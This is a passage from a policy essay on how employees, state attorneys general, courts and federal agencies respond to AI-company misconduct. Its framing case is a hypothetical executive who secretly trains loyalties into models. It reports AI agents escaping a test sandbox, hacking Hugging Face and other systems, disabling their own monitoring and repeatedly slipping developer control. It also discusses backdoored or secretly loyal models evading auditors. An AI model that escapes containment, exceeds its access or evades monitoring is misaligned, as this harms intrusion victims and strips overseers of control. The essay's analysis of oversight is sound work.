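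Employees can also supply evidence that nobody outside has. Sutskever and his colleagues compiled their 70 pages from inside the company, and METR depended on Korbak and others to understand what OpenAI's agents had done. Confidentiality rules still limit what employees can disclose, even though the 2024 agreements are gone. An employee who secretly collects logs may be breaking company policy even if she is right about what they show, and whistleblower law only partly protects her.

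But owning shares can discourage employees from speaking out. An engineer with most of her savings in company stock would lose money if an exposure brought the price down, and so would any colleagues she asked to join her. During the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, the planned share sale gave staff a reason to want the crisis over. Anthropic's listing could eventually weaken this effect, because employees who have sold their shares can better afford to resign.

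Employees might act differently if the conduct were more serious. None of those in these cases had to decide whether to stop a chief executive from taking control of a state. Many who would overlook poor candour or a harsh contract might refuse to take part in that, especially if they could go to prison for helping. But they would also have more to fear from him, and he would have had time to surround himself with people who would stay. Some might expect to share in what he gained. These cases don't show how many would refuse.

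Automation could make an employee walkout more damaging to an AI company for now, though it may eventually make one less effective. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic's researchers reported in June 2026 that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much each day as in 2024. As long as the models need engineers to direct them, the company loses about eight times as much output when an engineer leaves as it would have in 2024. An executive planning a power grab would therefore have good reason to wait until the models could direct themselves.

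## How regulators and courts have acted against AI companies

A walkout would hardly worry an executive who had waited until the company no longer needed its staff, but a subpoena or an injunction would still work. Regulators and courts have so far dealt only with misconduct less serious than a power grab, mostly at OpenAI and mostly since July 2026. The dates of those cases give a rough idea of how long officials take to act once misconduct becomes public.

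| Case | Exposure | First steps | Legal theory | Remedy sought | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face: California | 21 July 2026 | Investigation by early September (about 6 weeks), lawsuit on 16 November (118 days) | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Court-ordered safeguards, surrender of profits, penalties | No known ruling |
| Attack on Hugging Face: 15 states | 21 July 2026 | Joint letter on 3 August (13 days), Alabama subpoena on 24 August (34 days) | None pleaded yet | Preservation of records | Investigations open |
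| Attack on Hugging Face: Florida | 21 July 2026 | Motion on 28 September (69 days), within an older lawsuit | Deceptive practices, negligence, nuisance | No new models without outside approval | No known order |
| Escaped AI agents: Federal Trade Commission | 21 July 2026 | Early steps before the exposure, subpoenas on 14 October (85 days) | Unfair or deceptive practices | None yet | Investigation open |
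| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | September 2026, about three months after the breach | Florida's motion cited it by 28 September | Part of the Florida and California cases | As in those cases | Australia plans stricter AI rules |
| Release of GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | None known | Breach of California's SB 53 | Civil penalty | No known action |
| OpenAI's restructuring | September 2024 | California's letter on 6 December 2024 (over two months) | Charitable assets must serve the charity's purpose | Conditions on the plan | Settled in October 2025 |
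| *Musk v. OpenAI* | For-profit arm public since 2019 | Private lawsuit in summer 2024 (about 5 years) | Betrayal of the charity's mission | A halt to the restructuring | Dismissed in May 2026 |

### An attack that came to light within days

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and was running them in a sandbox, a closed test environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke into it, partly by using stolen credentials.

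Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. A week later, OpenAI revealed that the models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms, as House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a letter to the company at the end of the month.

Officials will seldom find it this easy to start an investigation. Hugging Face noticed the attack and published it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility within the week. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI for its help, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), so the company with the most obvious reason to sue seemed to have little wish to. An executive plotting a power grab would not confess, and the agencies he had harmed might not know that they were victims.

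California's new AI law, SB 53, played no part in exposing the attack. KQED explains that the law did not require OpenAI to report it, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety test the company was running. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, compared the attack to a food-poisoning outbreak linked to a lettuce supplier. The supplier had withdrawn its lettuce while federal inspectors investigated, but Calvin complained that OpenAI was telling people such an attack might happen again.

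### From a letter to a lawsuit

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Three weeks later one of them, the Alabama Attorney General, issued a subpoena and announced it in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena demanded, among other things, the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. In a power grab, a list like that could lead investigators to the right witnesses within days. It could also frighten those witnesses, because their employer would compile it.

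California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September, according to a Politico story summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

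The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was weak, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. OpenAI also allegedly ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped. The complaint says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that a swarm of them gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

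California makes two claims against OpenAI, both under old and general laws. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, concerns misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other people's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The second is that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance because its potential harm outweighs its social value.

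The complaint's caption cites both of these laws but not SB 53. The new law could still matter, because a breach of it might count as an unlawful business practice, but the state evidently did not need it to sue. This supports the suggestion that a determined attorney general could apply broad laws to conduct that no legislature had foreseen, though no judge has yet ruled on whether these laws cover such conduct.

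OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering the subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

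### What California could win

The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each customer whom OpenAI had misled about safety, a million such customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct.

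Neither sum would stop a power grab, because the executive would expect to gain something worth more than money. An injunction could be more useful. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the state wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. That order makes sense for a careless company, but a plotting executive would control the people who read the monitors. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of a company's property. A receiver who held the credentials to the models would be a much stronger remedy against a plotting executive than better monitoring.

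Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could also reveal more about what happened, because each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. An initial exposure can therefore lead to a more complete one. Myrow adds that the public may learn much less if the parties settle before trial.

California sued OpenAI even though it had a financial reason not to. AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Rose Hadshar worries that governments that depend on AI revenue will not confront AI companies. California was willing to file a complaint, but it might hesitate more before asking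 a judge to shut OpenAI down.

### An allegation under the new law

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the group said OpenAI's own safety framework required. The law makes that framework binding. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could work autonomously over long periods, and that it believed this one could not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI based this belief on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and that it admitted having no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Calvin and some safety researchers disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework.

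The Midas Project accused OpenAI again in September, and California is not known to have penalised the company over either accusation. The February dispute shows a weakness in a law that enforces companies' own promises. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and ran the tests used to decide whether it applied. If a framework said that no one person could alter "a significant training run", an executive accused of secretly training a model could similarly argue that the run was not significant.

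### The federal inquiry and the Medicare breach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took early steps towards investigating AI companies before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify. When it confirmed the investigation, it had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

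Myrow notes that such inquiries can take years. In 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking how the company handled personal data and developed its models. Three years later, the agency was again asking OpenAI about its safeguards.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said he avoids describing AI systems as if they were people. In his view, a tool isn't to blame when it does what someone told it to do. OpenAI can object that nobody told its agents to attack Hugging Face. An executive who had ordered a secret loyalty could not make that objection, so an insider power grab might give the FTC a simpler case than the one it is investigating.

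Any measure of how long these responses took has to start at exposure, so it leaves out the time before that. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent trying to retrieve information from an Australian government portal of health statistics got into files that were not public. OpenAI said the agent had reached no personal health data, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over 'rogue' AI agents*. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that Australia was planning tougher action on AI.

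For three months, no Australian official could have responded, whatever their authority or determination. Reuters found that AI companies often delayed disclosure like this, reporting their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

But one exposure can lead to others. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked into three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Meta then disclosed a hack by one of its models. OpenAI promised on 16 September to lean towards disclosing incidents even when unsure they mattered. Companies have less reason to hide accidents once their rivals have admitted to similar ones, though a plotter would gain nothing from admitting a deliberate crime.

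### Judging a company on evidence it controls

Outsiders often know only what a company chooses to show them. In October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had shown METR some examples that it withheld from the public, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

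In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but an executive with something to hide could give the same one, and someone who had read only the redacted report could not tell whether it was being used to hide something.

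METR saw this evidence because Anthropic agreed to show it. The FTC can demand evidence by law, and Mint reports that it plans to demand information from METR as well as the companies. That could give officials an independent account of what happened inside a company, but it might also make companies more careful about what they show evaluators. If California is right about how OpenAI treated the state's subpoenas, a legal demand doesn't guarantee an answer.

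### A bargain and a lawsuit over OpenAI's mission

The attorneys general of California and Delaware got more from OpenAI in 2025 than any court has. OpenAI began as a charity, and its founding documents irrevocably dedicate its assets to a charitable purpose. In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to move control of its business from the nonprofit to a for-profit company. California's attorney general wrote on 6 December to ask how OpenAI would transfer the charity's assets and what they were worth, according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

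OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so Delaware and California could complicate its plan or possibly stop it. In September 2025, days after the parents of a 16-year-old blamed ChatGPT for his suicide, the two states' attorneys general met the company's lawyers and wrote that the recent deaths were "unacceptable". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told The San Francisco Standard that he expected a response in days or weeks (*California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, 2025). OpenAI had already announced parental controls that week. By the end of October, the attorneys general had obtained the commitments that give the nonprofit and its safety committee their powers over the business.

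They did not have to prove that OpenAI had broken any law. OpenAI wanted something they could withhold, so it had a reason to agree quickly to their terms. Large companies regularly ask officials for permission to merge, connect a data centre to the grid or sell shares, though an executive in the middle of a power grab would try to avoid needing it. An official who held such a decision when the logs came out could demand the models' credentials as a condition of approval.

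In May 2026, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced that more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups had asked Bonta to revisit the deal. The groups said it did too little to protect the charity's mission and money, and cited new evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which had just come to trial.

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in federal court in August 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable mission. That November, he asked for a preliminary injunction to block the restructuring. The judge refused in March 2025 because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, but offered to bring the trial forward. The trial still did not take place until spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge dismissed them in May, 21 months after he sued.

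So nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. An appeal would have to overturn the finding about timing before any court could reach that question. OpenAI had openly run a for-profit arm since 2019, and a court can refuse to hear people who knew, or should have known, about a wrong and waited years to sue.

This should be less of a problem after a sudden exposure, because the time limit for many claims starts only when the victim could have discovered the wrong. It could matter more in a slow takeover. In one variant of Alex Kastner's scenario, the executive alters a document on the models' behaviour in his favour, and employees notice but do nothing. He could later argue that everyone concerned had known for years.

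### Whether months are fast enough

These cases give some reason to hope that institutions will respond. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its disclosure, and California found a legal theory and filed a lawsuit within four months, over a kind of accident that had almost never happened before. Officials from both parties took part, and they didn't wait for new legislation or give up when the company argued that its rivals had the same problem.

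However, the dangerous conduct continued while they investigated. The agent that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop got out on 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face disclosure. OpenAI alone decided when to pause training afterwards and when to resume it. In October it reported that some of its agents had been able to disable their own monitoring. Public safety depended throughout on the company's willingness to stop, which nobody could expect of an executive trying to seize power.

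In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive orders the tampering in August 2027, and the government shuts down the rival AI projects in early 2028. If somebody had exposed him at once and California had acted as fast as it did in 2026, the state would have sued around December, and no court would have ruled before the rivals closed. A case as slow as Musk's would have ended in spring 2029, after the executive's ally had won the presidency. A pending lawsuit might still have helped, because the government would have found it hard to give the rivals' computing power to a company whose chief executive was accused of corrupting the models.

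Officials would probably also move faster against a power grab. In the Hugging Face case they were dealing with an accident, and the company responsible was working with the victim. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion, people would call it dangerous cyber-espionage and expect indictments or sanctions. Logs in which an executive orders such an attack would be evidence of intent, which was missing in July. Police with evidence of a crime can get a search warrant in hours and don't have to negotiate over which documents the company will send.

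### Emergency orders

Civil courts can also act within hours. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The party requesting the order must swear to specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard, and its lawyer must explain why the judge should not wait. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for a similar period.

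To keep the restrictions in place until the trial, the party needs a preliminary injunction. Besides showing a likely win and irreparable harm, it must show that it would suffer more without the order than the other side would under it, and that the order would serve the public interest. California courts require less of the state's own officials. If a statute allows the government to seek an injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, the courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, which an AI company facing a shutdown would certainly try to do.

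Florida has tried to get an order of this kind. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University, and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. On 28 September he filed a 39-page motion to stop OpenAI, while the case continued, from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

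The motion relied largely on statements by people at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board, saw "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make an extremely strong case that humans would keep control of them. Uthmeier wrote that the company had asked the government to restrain it, and that he was answering its "cry for help".

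Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* notes that the Florida law Uthmeier cited makes an injunction effective throughout the state, but the order may not reach model development elsewhere. OpenAI also tried to move the lawsuit to federal court. A federal judge sent it back, but an executive who wanted to delay the case would benefit from any dispute over which court should hear it.

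The newspaper case would be better suited to an emergency order than Florida's was. Florida asked a judge to halt a whole company's research because of what its models might do. After the logs came out, an attorney general could ask for a much narrower order, such as one that made the executive surrender his credentials, barred anyone from deleting the training records, and stopped the company from supplying the models named in the logs. The two engineers who vouched for the logs could swear to the facts, and a security hole found at the location recorded in the logs would help show that the harm was immediate.

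She would still need a legal claim that was likely to succeed. The company's deception of the agencies that paid for the models would probably give her a stronger claim than the secret training. A federal court order would also bind anyone who knew about it and actively helped the company disobey. A cloud provider that had been honouring its contract while it waited for a judge to rule would then have a legal reason to switch off the machines.

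## When the government shields or depends on the company

That cloud provider would be in a much harder position if a judge ordered it to switch off the machines and the Pentagon ordered it to keep them running. Warrants, federal charges and court orders all depend on the executive branch wanting to stop the power grab, or at least staying out of the way. State complicity means that officials who could stop the wrongdoing help it, protect it or deliberately do nothing. US law already gives these officials several ways to block a remedy without openly defying a court.

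### Legal shields

| Shield | What it needs | What it blocks | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An authorised official, and information that the government owns or controls | Sharing and publishing evidence | The President, or occasionally a judge |
| State secrets privilege | A formal claim by the head of a department | Use of evidence in a lawsuit, and sometimes the whole suit | The judge |
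| Non-prosecution | A decision by the Justice Department | Federal charges | The President or a later administration, but no court |
| Pardon | The President's decision | Punishment for past federal crimes | Nobody |
| Retroactive immunity | An Act of Congress | Lawsuits over past conduct | The courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
| Emergency powers | A presidential finding under a statute | Attempts by suppliers or litigants to cut the company off | The courts, or Congress by passing a law |

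The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it would have trouble classifying the logs of a private experiment. It could easily classify logs of work on a defence contract, which gives an executive planning a power grab a reason to do it inside a secret project. The presidential order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, but the officials who apply the order might have lawbreaking of their own to hide.

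The government has less power to keep classified documents secret once a newspaper has them. In 1971 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 not to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But prosecutors could still charge the engineers who leaked classified logs, which might deter other witnesses from speaking.

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security. The judge decides whether the danger is real but may do so without reading the evidence. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a fatal plane crash from the victims' widows. One victim's daughter found the declassified report almost fifty years later. It described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

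A presidential pardon doesn't cover state crimes or future conduct, and it leaves an injunction in force. But a president can pardon criminal contempt of a federal court, which removes one of the penalties for violating the injunction. Declining to prosecute is even simpler than a pardon, because it requires no public announcement and federal courts will not order prosecutors to bring charges.

Emergency powers could do the most to keep the models running. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. Officials could try to use it to make a cloud company keep serving the executive's models. The Act also protects companies from some claims for damages when they obey such an order. Courts can sometimes step in quickly. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman less than two months after he seized the country's steel mills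 during the Korean War. But he had acted without a statute, and officials who could cite one would have a better case.

### The warrantless wiretapping case

The closest documented precedent for such a shield began in October 2001, when President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required an order from a special court for such surveillance, made illegal surveillance a crime and allowed victims to sue. Telephone companies helped the agency anyway.

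The New York Times revealed the programme on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the White House's request. Bush confirmed it the next day and defended it as lawful. In January 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, documents showing that equipment copied internet traffic and sent it to a secret room in an AT&T building in San Francisco. The group sued AT&T at the end of that month on behalf of Tash Hepting and other customers.

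Dozens of similar suits followed, and most went to the same judge, Vaughn Walker. The government joined *Hepting v. AT&T* and claimed the state secrets privilege. In July 2006, Walker refused to dismiss the case because the government and AT&T had already disclosed so much that the subject was hardly a secret. So exposure had weakened one of the government's main defenses, and the customers had a credible claim under a clear law.

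Other investigators had less success. The Justice Department's ethics office opened an inquiry into the lawyers who had approved the programme, but closed it in 2006 because Bush had refused its staff the security clearances they needed. Officials in five states asked telephone companies what they had handed over, and the federal government sued to block their inquiries. The administration did put the surveillance under the special court's supervision in January 2007, so the exposure probably helped change the conduct.

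In July 2008 Congress ended the lawsuits against the companies by passing the FISA Amendments Act, which the Senate approved by 69 votes to 28. A judge had to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had helped after receiving written assurance that the President had authorised the surveillance and that it was lawful. The judge could refuse only if the certificate lacked substantial evidence, and the government could submit that evidence in secret. The Act also barred states from investigating the companies' help. The ACLU's *Hepting Appeals Court Judges Punt to Lower Court* (2008) complained that Congress had legalised the whole programme "and then some".

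The appeals court returned *Hepting* to Walker that August because of the new Act, and he dismissed it on 3 June 2009, according to emptywheel's *Vaughn Walker Dismisses Challenge to Retroactive Immunity* (2009). The customers' lawyers argued that Congress had unconstitutionally taken away their claims and violated the separation of powers, according to ACLU of Illinois' *Judge Rules Telecoms Have Immunity Under Unconstitutional FISA Amendments Act*. Courthouse News reported that a three-judge panel unanimously rejected the argument. The panel's December 2011 ruling relied partly on the customers' continued right to sue the government, EFF notes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012, almost seven years after the exposure.

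The right to sue the government did little to help the people who used it. The same panel revived *Jewel v. NSA*, a suit against the agency, but judges later ruled that the customers could not prove their claims without secret evidence, and the case ended in 2022. In a separate suit, two lawyers for an Islamic charity won damages for illegal surveillance, but an appeals court overturned the award in 2012 because Congress had not clearly allowed such claims against the government.

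This case shows that a government can remove a legal remedy even after admitting the conduct. But the telephone companies were helping the government, not trying to control it. Supporters of immunity argued that it was unfair to punish companies for answering a president's request after a terrorist attack, and that others might refuse to help in the next emergency. Congress would have less sympathy for an executive who had corrupted models for his own benefit. He would have the best chance of similar treatment if he claimed that officials had asked him to do it.

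### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government's recent relations with AI companies have been less protective and more erratic. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

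Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, later noted that the two threats were inconsistent, because the company could hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

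Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. But Hegseth required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 4 March, a day after he formally applied the label, one of his under secretaries emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April the NSA was reportedly using the company's newest model, Mythos. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites later reports that the agency used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

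If officials need six months to replace the models of a company they call a saboteur, they would also find it hard to cut off a company whose executive really was a saboteur. However, the Pentagon had other suppliers, as Hegseth told Anthropic, so its dependence was limited to months.

In a four-page memo, the Pentagon justified the label by warning of hidden biases and backdoors in a model controlled by a "hostile party". That is close to what the logs show in the newspaper case, but here the government had almost no evidence. Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The Pentagon and cloud providers also test each new model before approving it. This is partly reassuring, because an executive could not change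 a deployed model at will. But a loyalty trained into the model before deployment would already be there, and the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiments usually missed such loyalties.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. The statute in her case concerned sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description.

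On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the label under the other statute. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble motives but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The ruling covers the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' defence work, but not the rest of the government.

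Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that officials could now blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions they disliked. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

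If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon could respond to an exposed power grab by immediately dropping the accused company's models from defence work, without proving why the executive had tampered with them. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court required only that the Secretary's decision be reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour. But the Pentagon alone decides whether to use this power, so an executive with friends there would have little to fear from it.

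The dispute could also make a true accusation harder to believe. A guilty executive could say that officials were punishing him for his opinions, as Lin found they had punished Anthropic. Judges would then have good reason to examine the government's evidence closely, which would give the executive more time.

### A secret framework and a public promise

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced AI models. It asks companies to let the government review the models for up to 30 days before release, but it expressly creates no licensing requirement, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains. The review concentrates on advanced hacking abilities and other threats to national security. Officials could therefore review a secretly loyal model for a month without checking it for secret loyalties.

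The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, objects that the government is classifying the details even though most staff at AI companies lack security clearances.

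Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers or let companies train their models to pass. But if a government test revealed a secret loyalty, officials could classify that result too. An engineer who then told a newspaper would risk prison as well as her job. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability. Outsiders would also find it hard to show that officials had broken a rule that was never published.

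On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page promise that the companies would police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to read the reports. Trump also planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

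Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* points out that it has no legal force and sets no penalties. Most of the signers were chief executives, the people most likely to lead an insider power grab. The promise to stop models from accessing other systems "in unintended ways" leaves a gap because an executive may intend the access. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap. The auditors may be more useful, because if the company kept its promise and they reported directly to independent directors, the board would have evidence unfiltered by the chief executive.

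### How the government withdrew two models

In June the government was able to act without the secret framework or the companies' promises. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way to make Anthropic's Fable model perform hacking tasks that its safeguards should have prevented. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

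S&P Global (2026) reported that Commerce did not put the order through the usual interagency review, and that an official told Congress it didn't have to. Commerce's legal authority for the order was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June, before any known ruling in the case.

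A willing government could use the same power on the morning a newspaper published the logs, without first waiting for Congress, proving a crime or settling the limits of export law. This is strong evidence that exposure need not fail just because institutions are slow. Amazon's part in June is also encouraging because it shows that a company other than the AI developer can find a problem and get senior officials to act on it.

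The government had almost as much freedom in deciding how to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again, while the controls stayed in place for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If officials had been allied with a plotting executive, they could have used such a list to give only their own side access to one of the world's most capable models.

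More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed Anthropic's argument that other models had similar abilities. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos stayed limited to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council. Bove described the result as a "fragile truce". The two sides negotiated the terms in private, so other companies could not use them to predict what would get their own models withdrawn or restored.

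Courts do little to correct government inaction. A company can ask a judge to overturn an order, but the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If Commerce read the logs and chose to do nothing, the agencies and citizens harmed by the executive would probably have no way to make the department act.

### Why officials might let it happen

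Officials might protect an exposed executive because they are part of the plot, because they fear a foreign rival more than they fear him, or because he has deceived them. Different people are able to respond in each case, but outsiders might not be able to tell the cases apart. In all three, the government might announce that it had reviewed the logs and had full confidence in the company.

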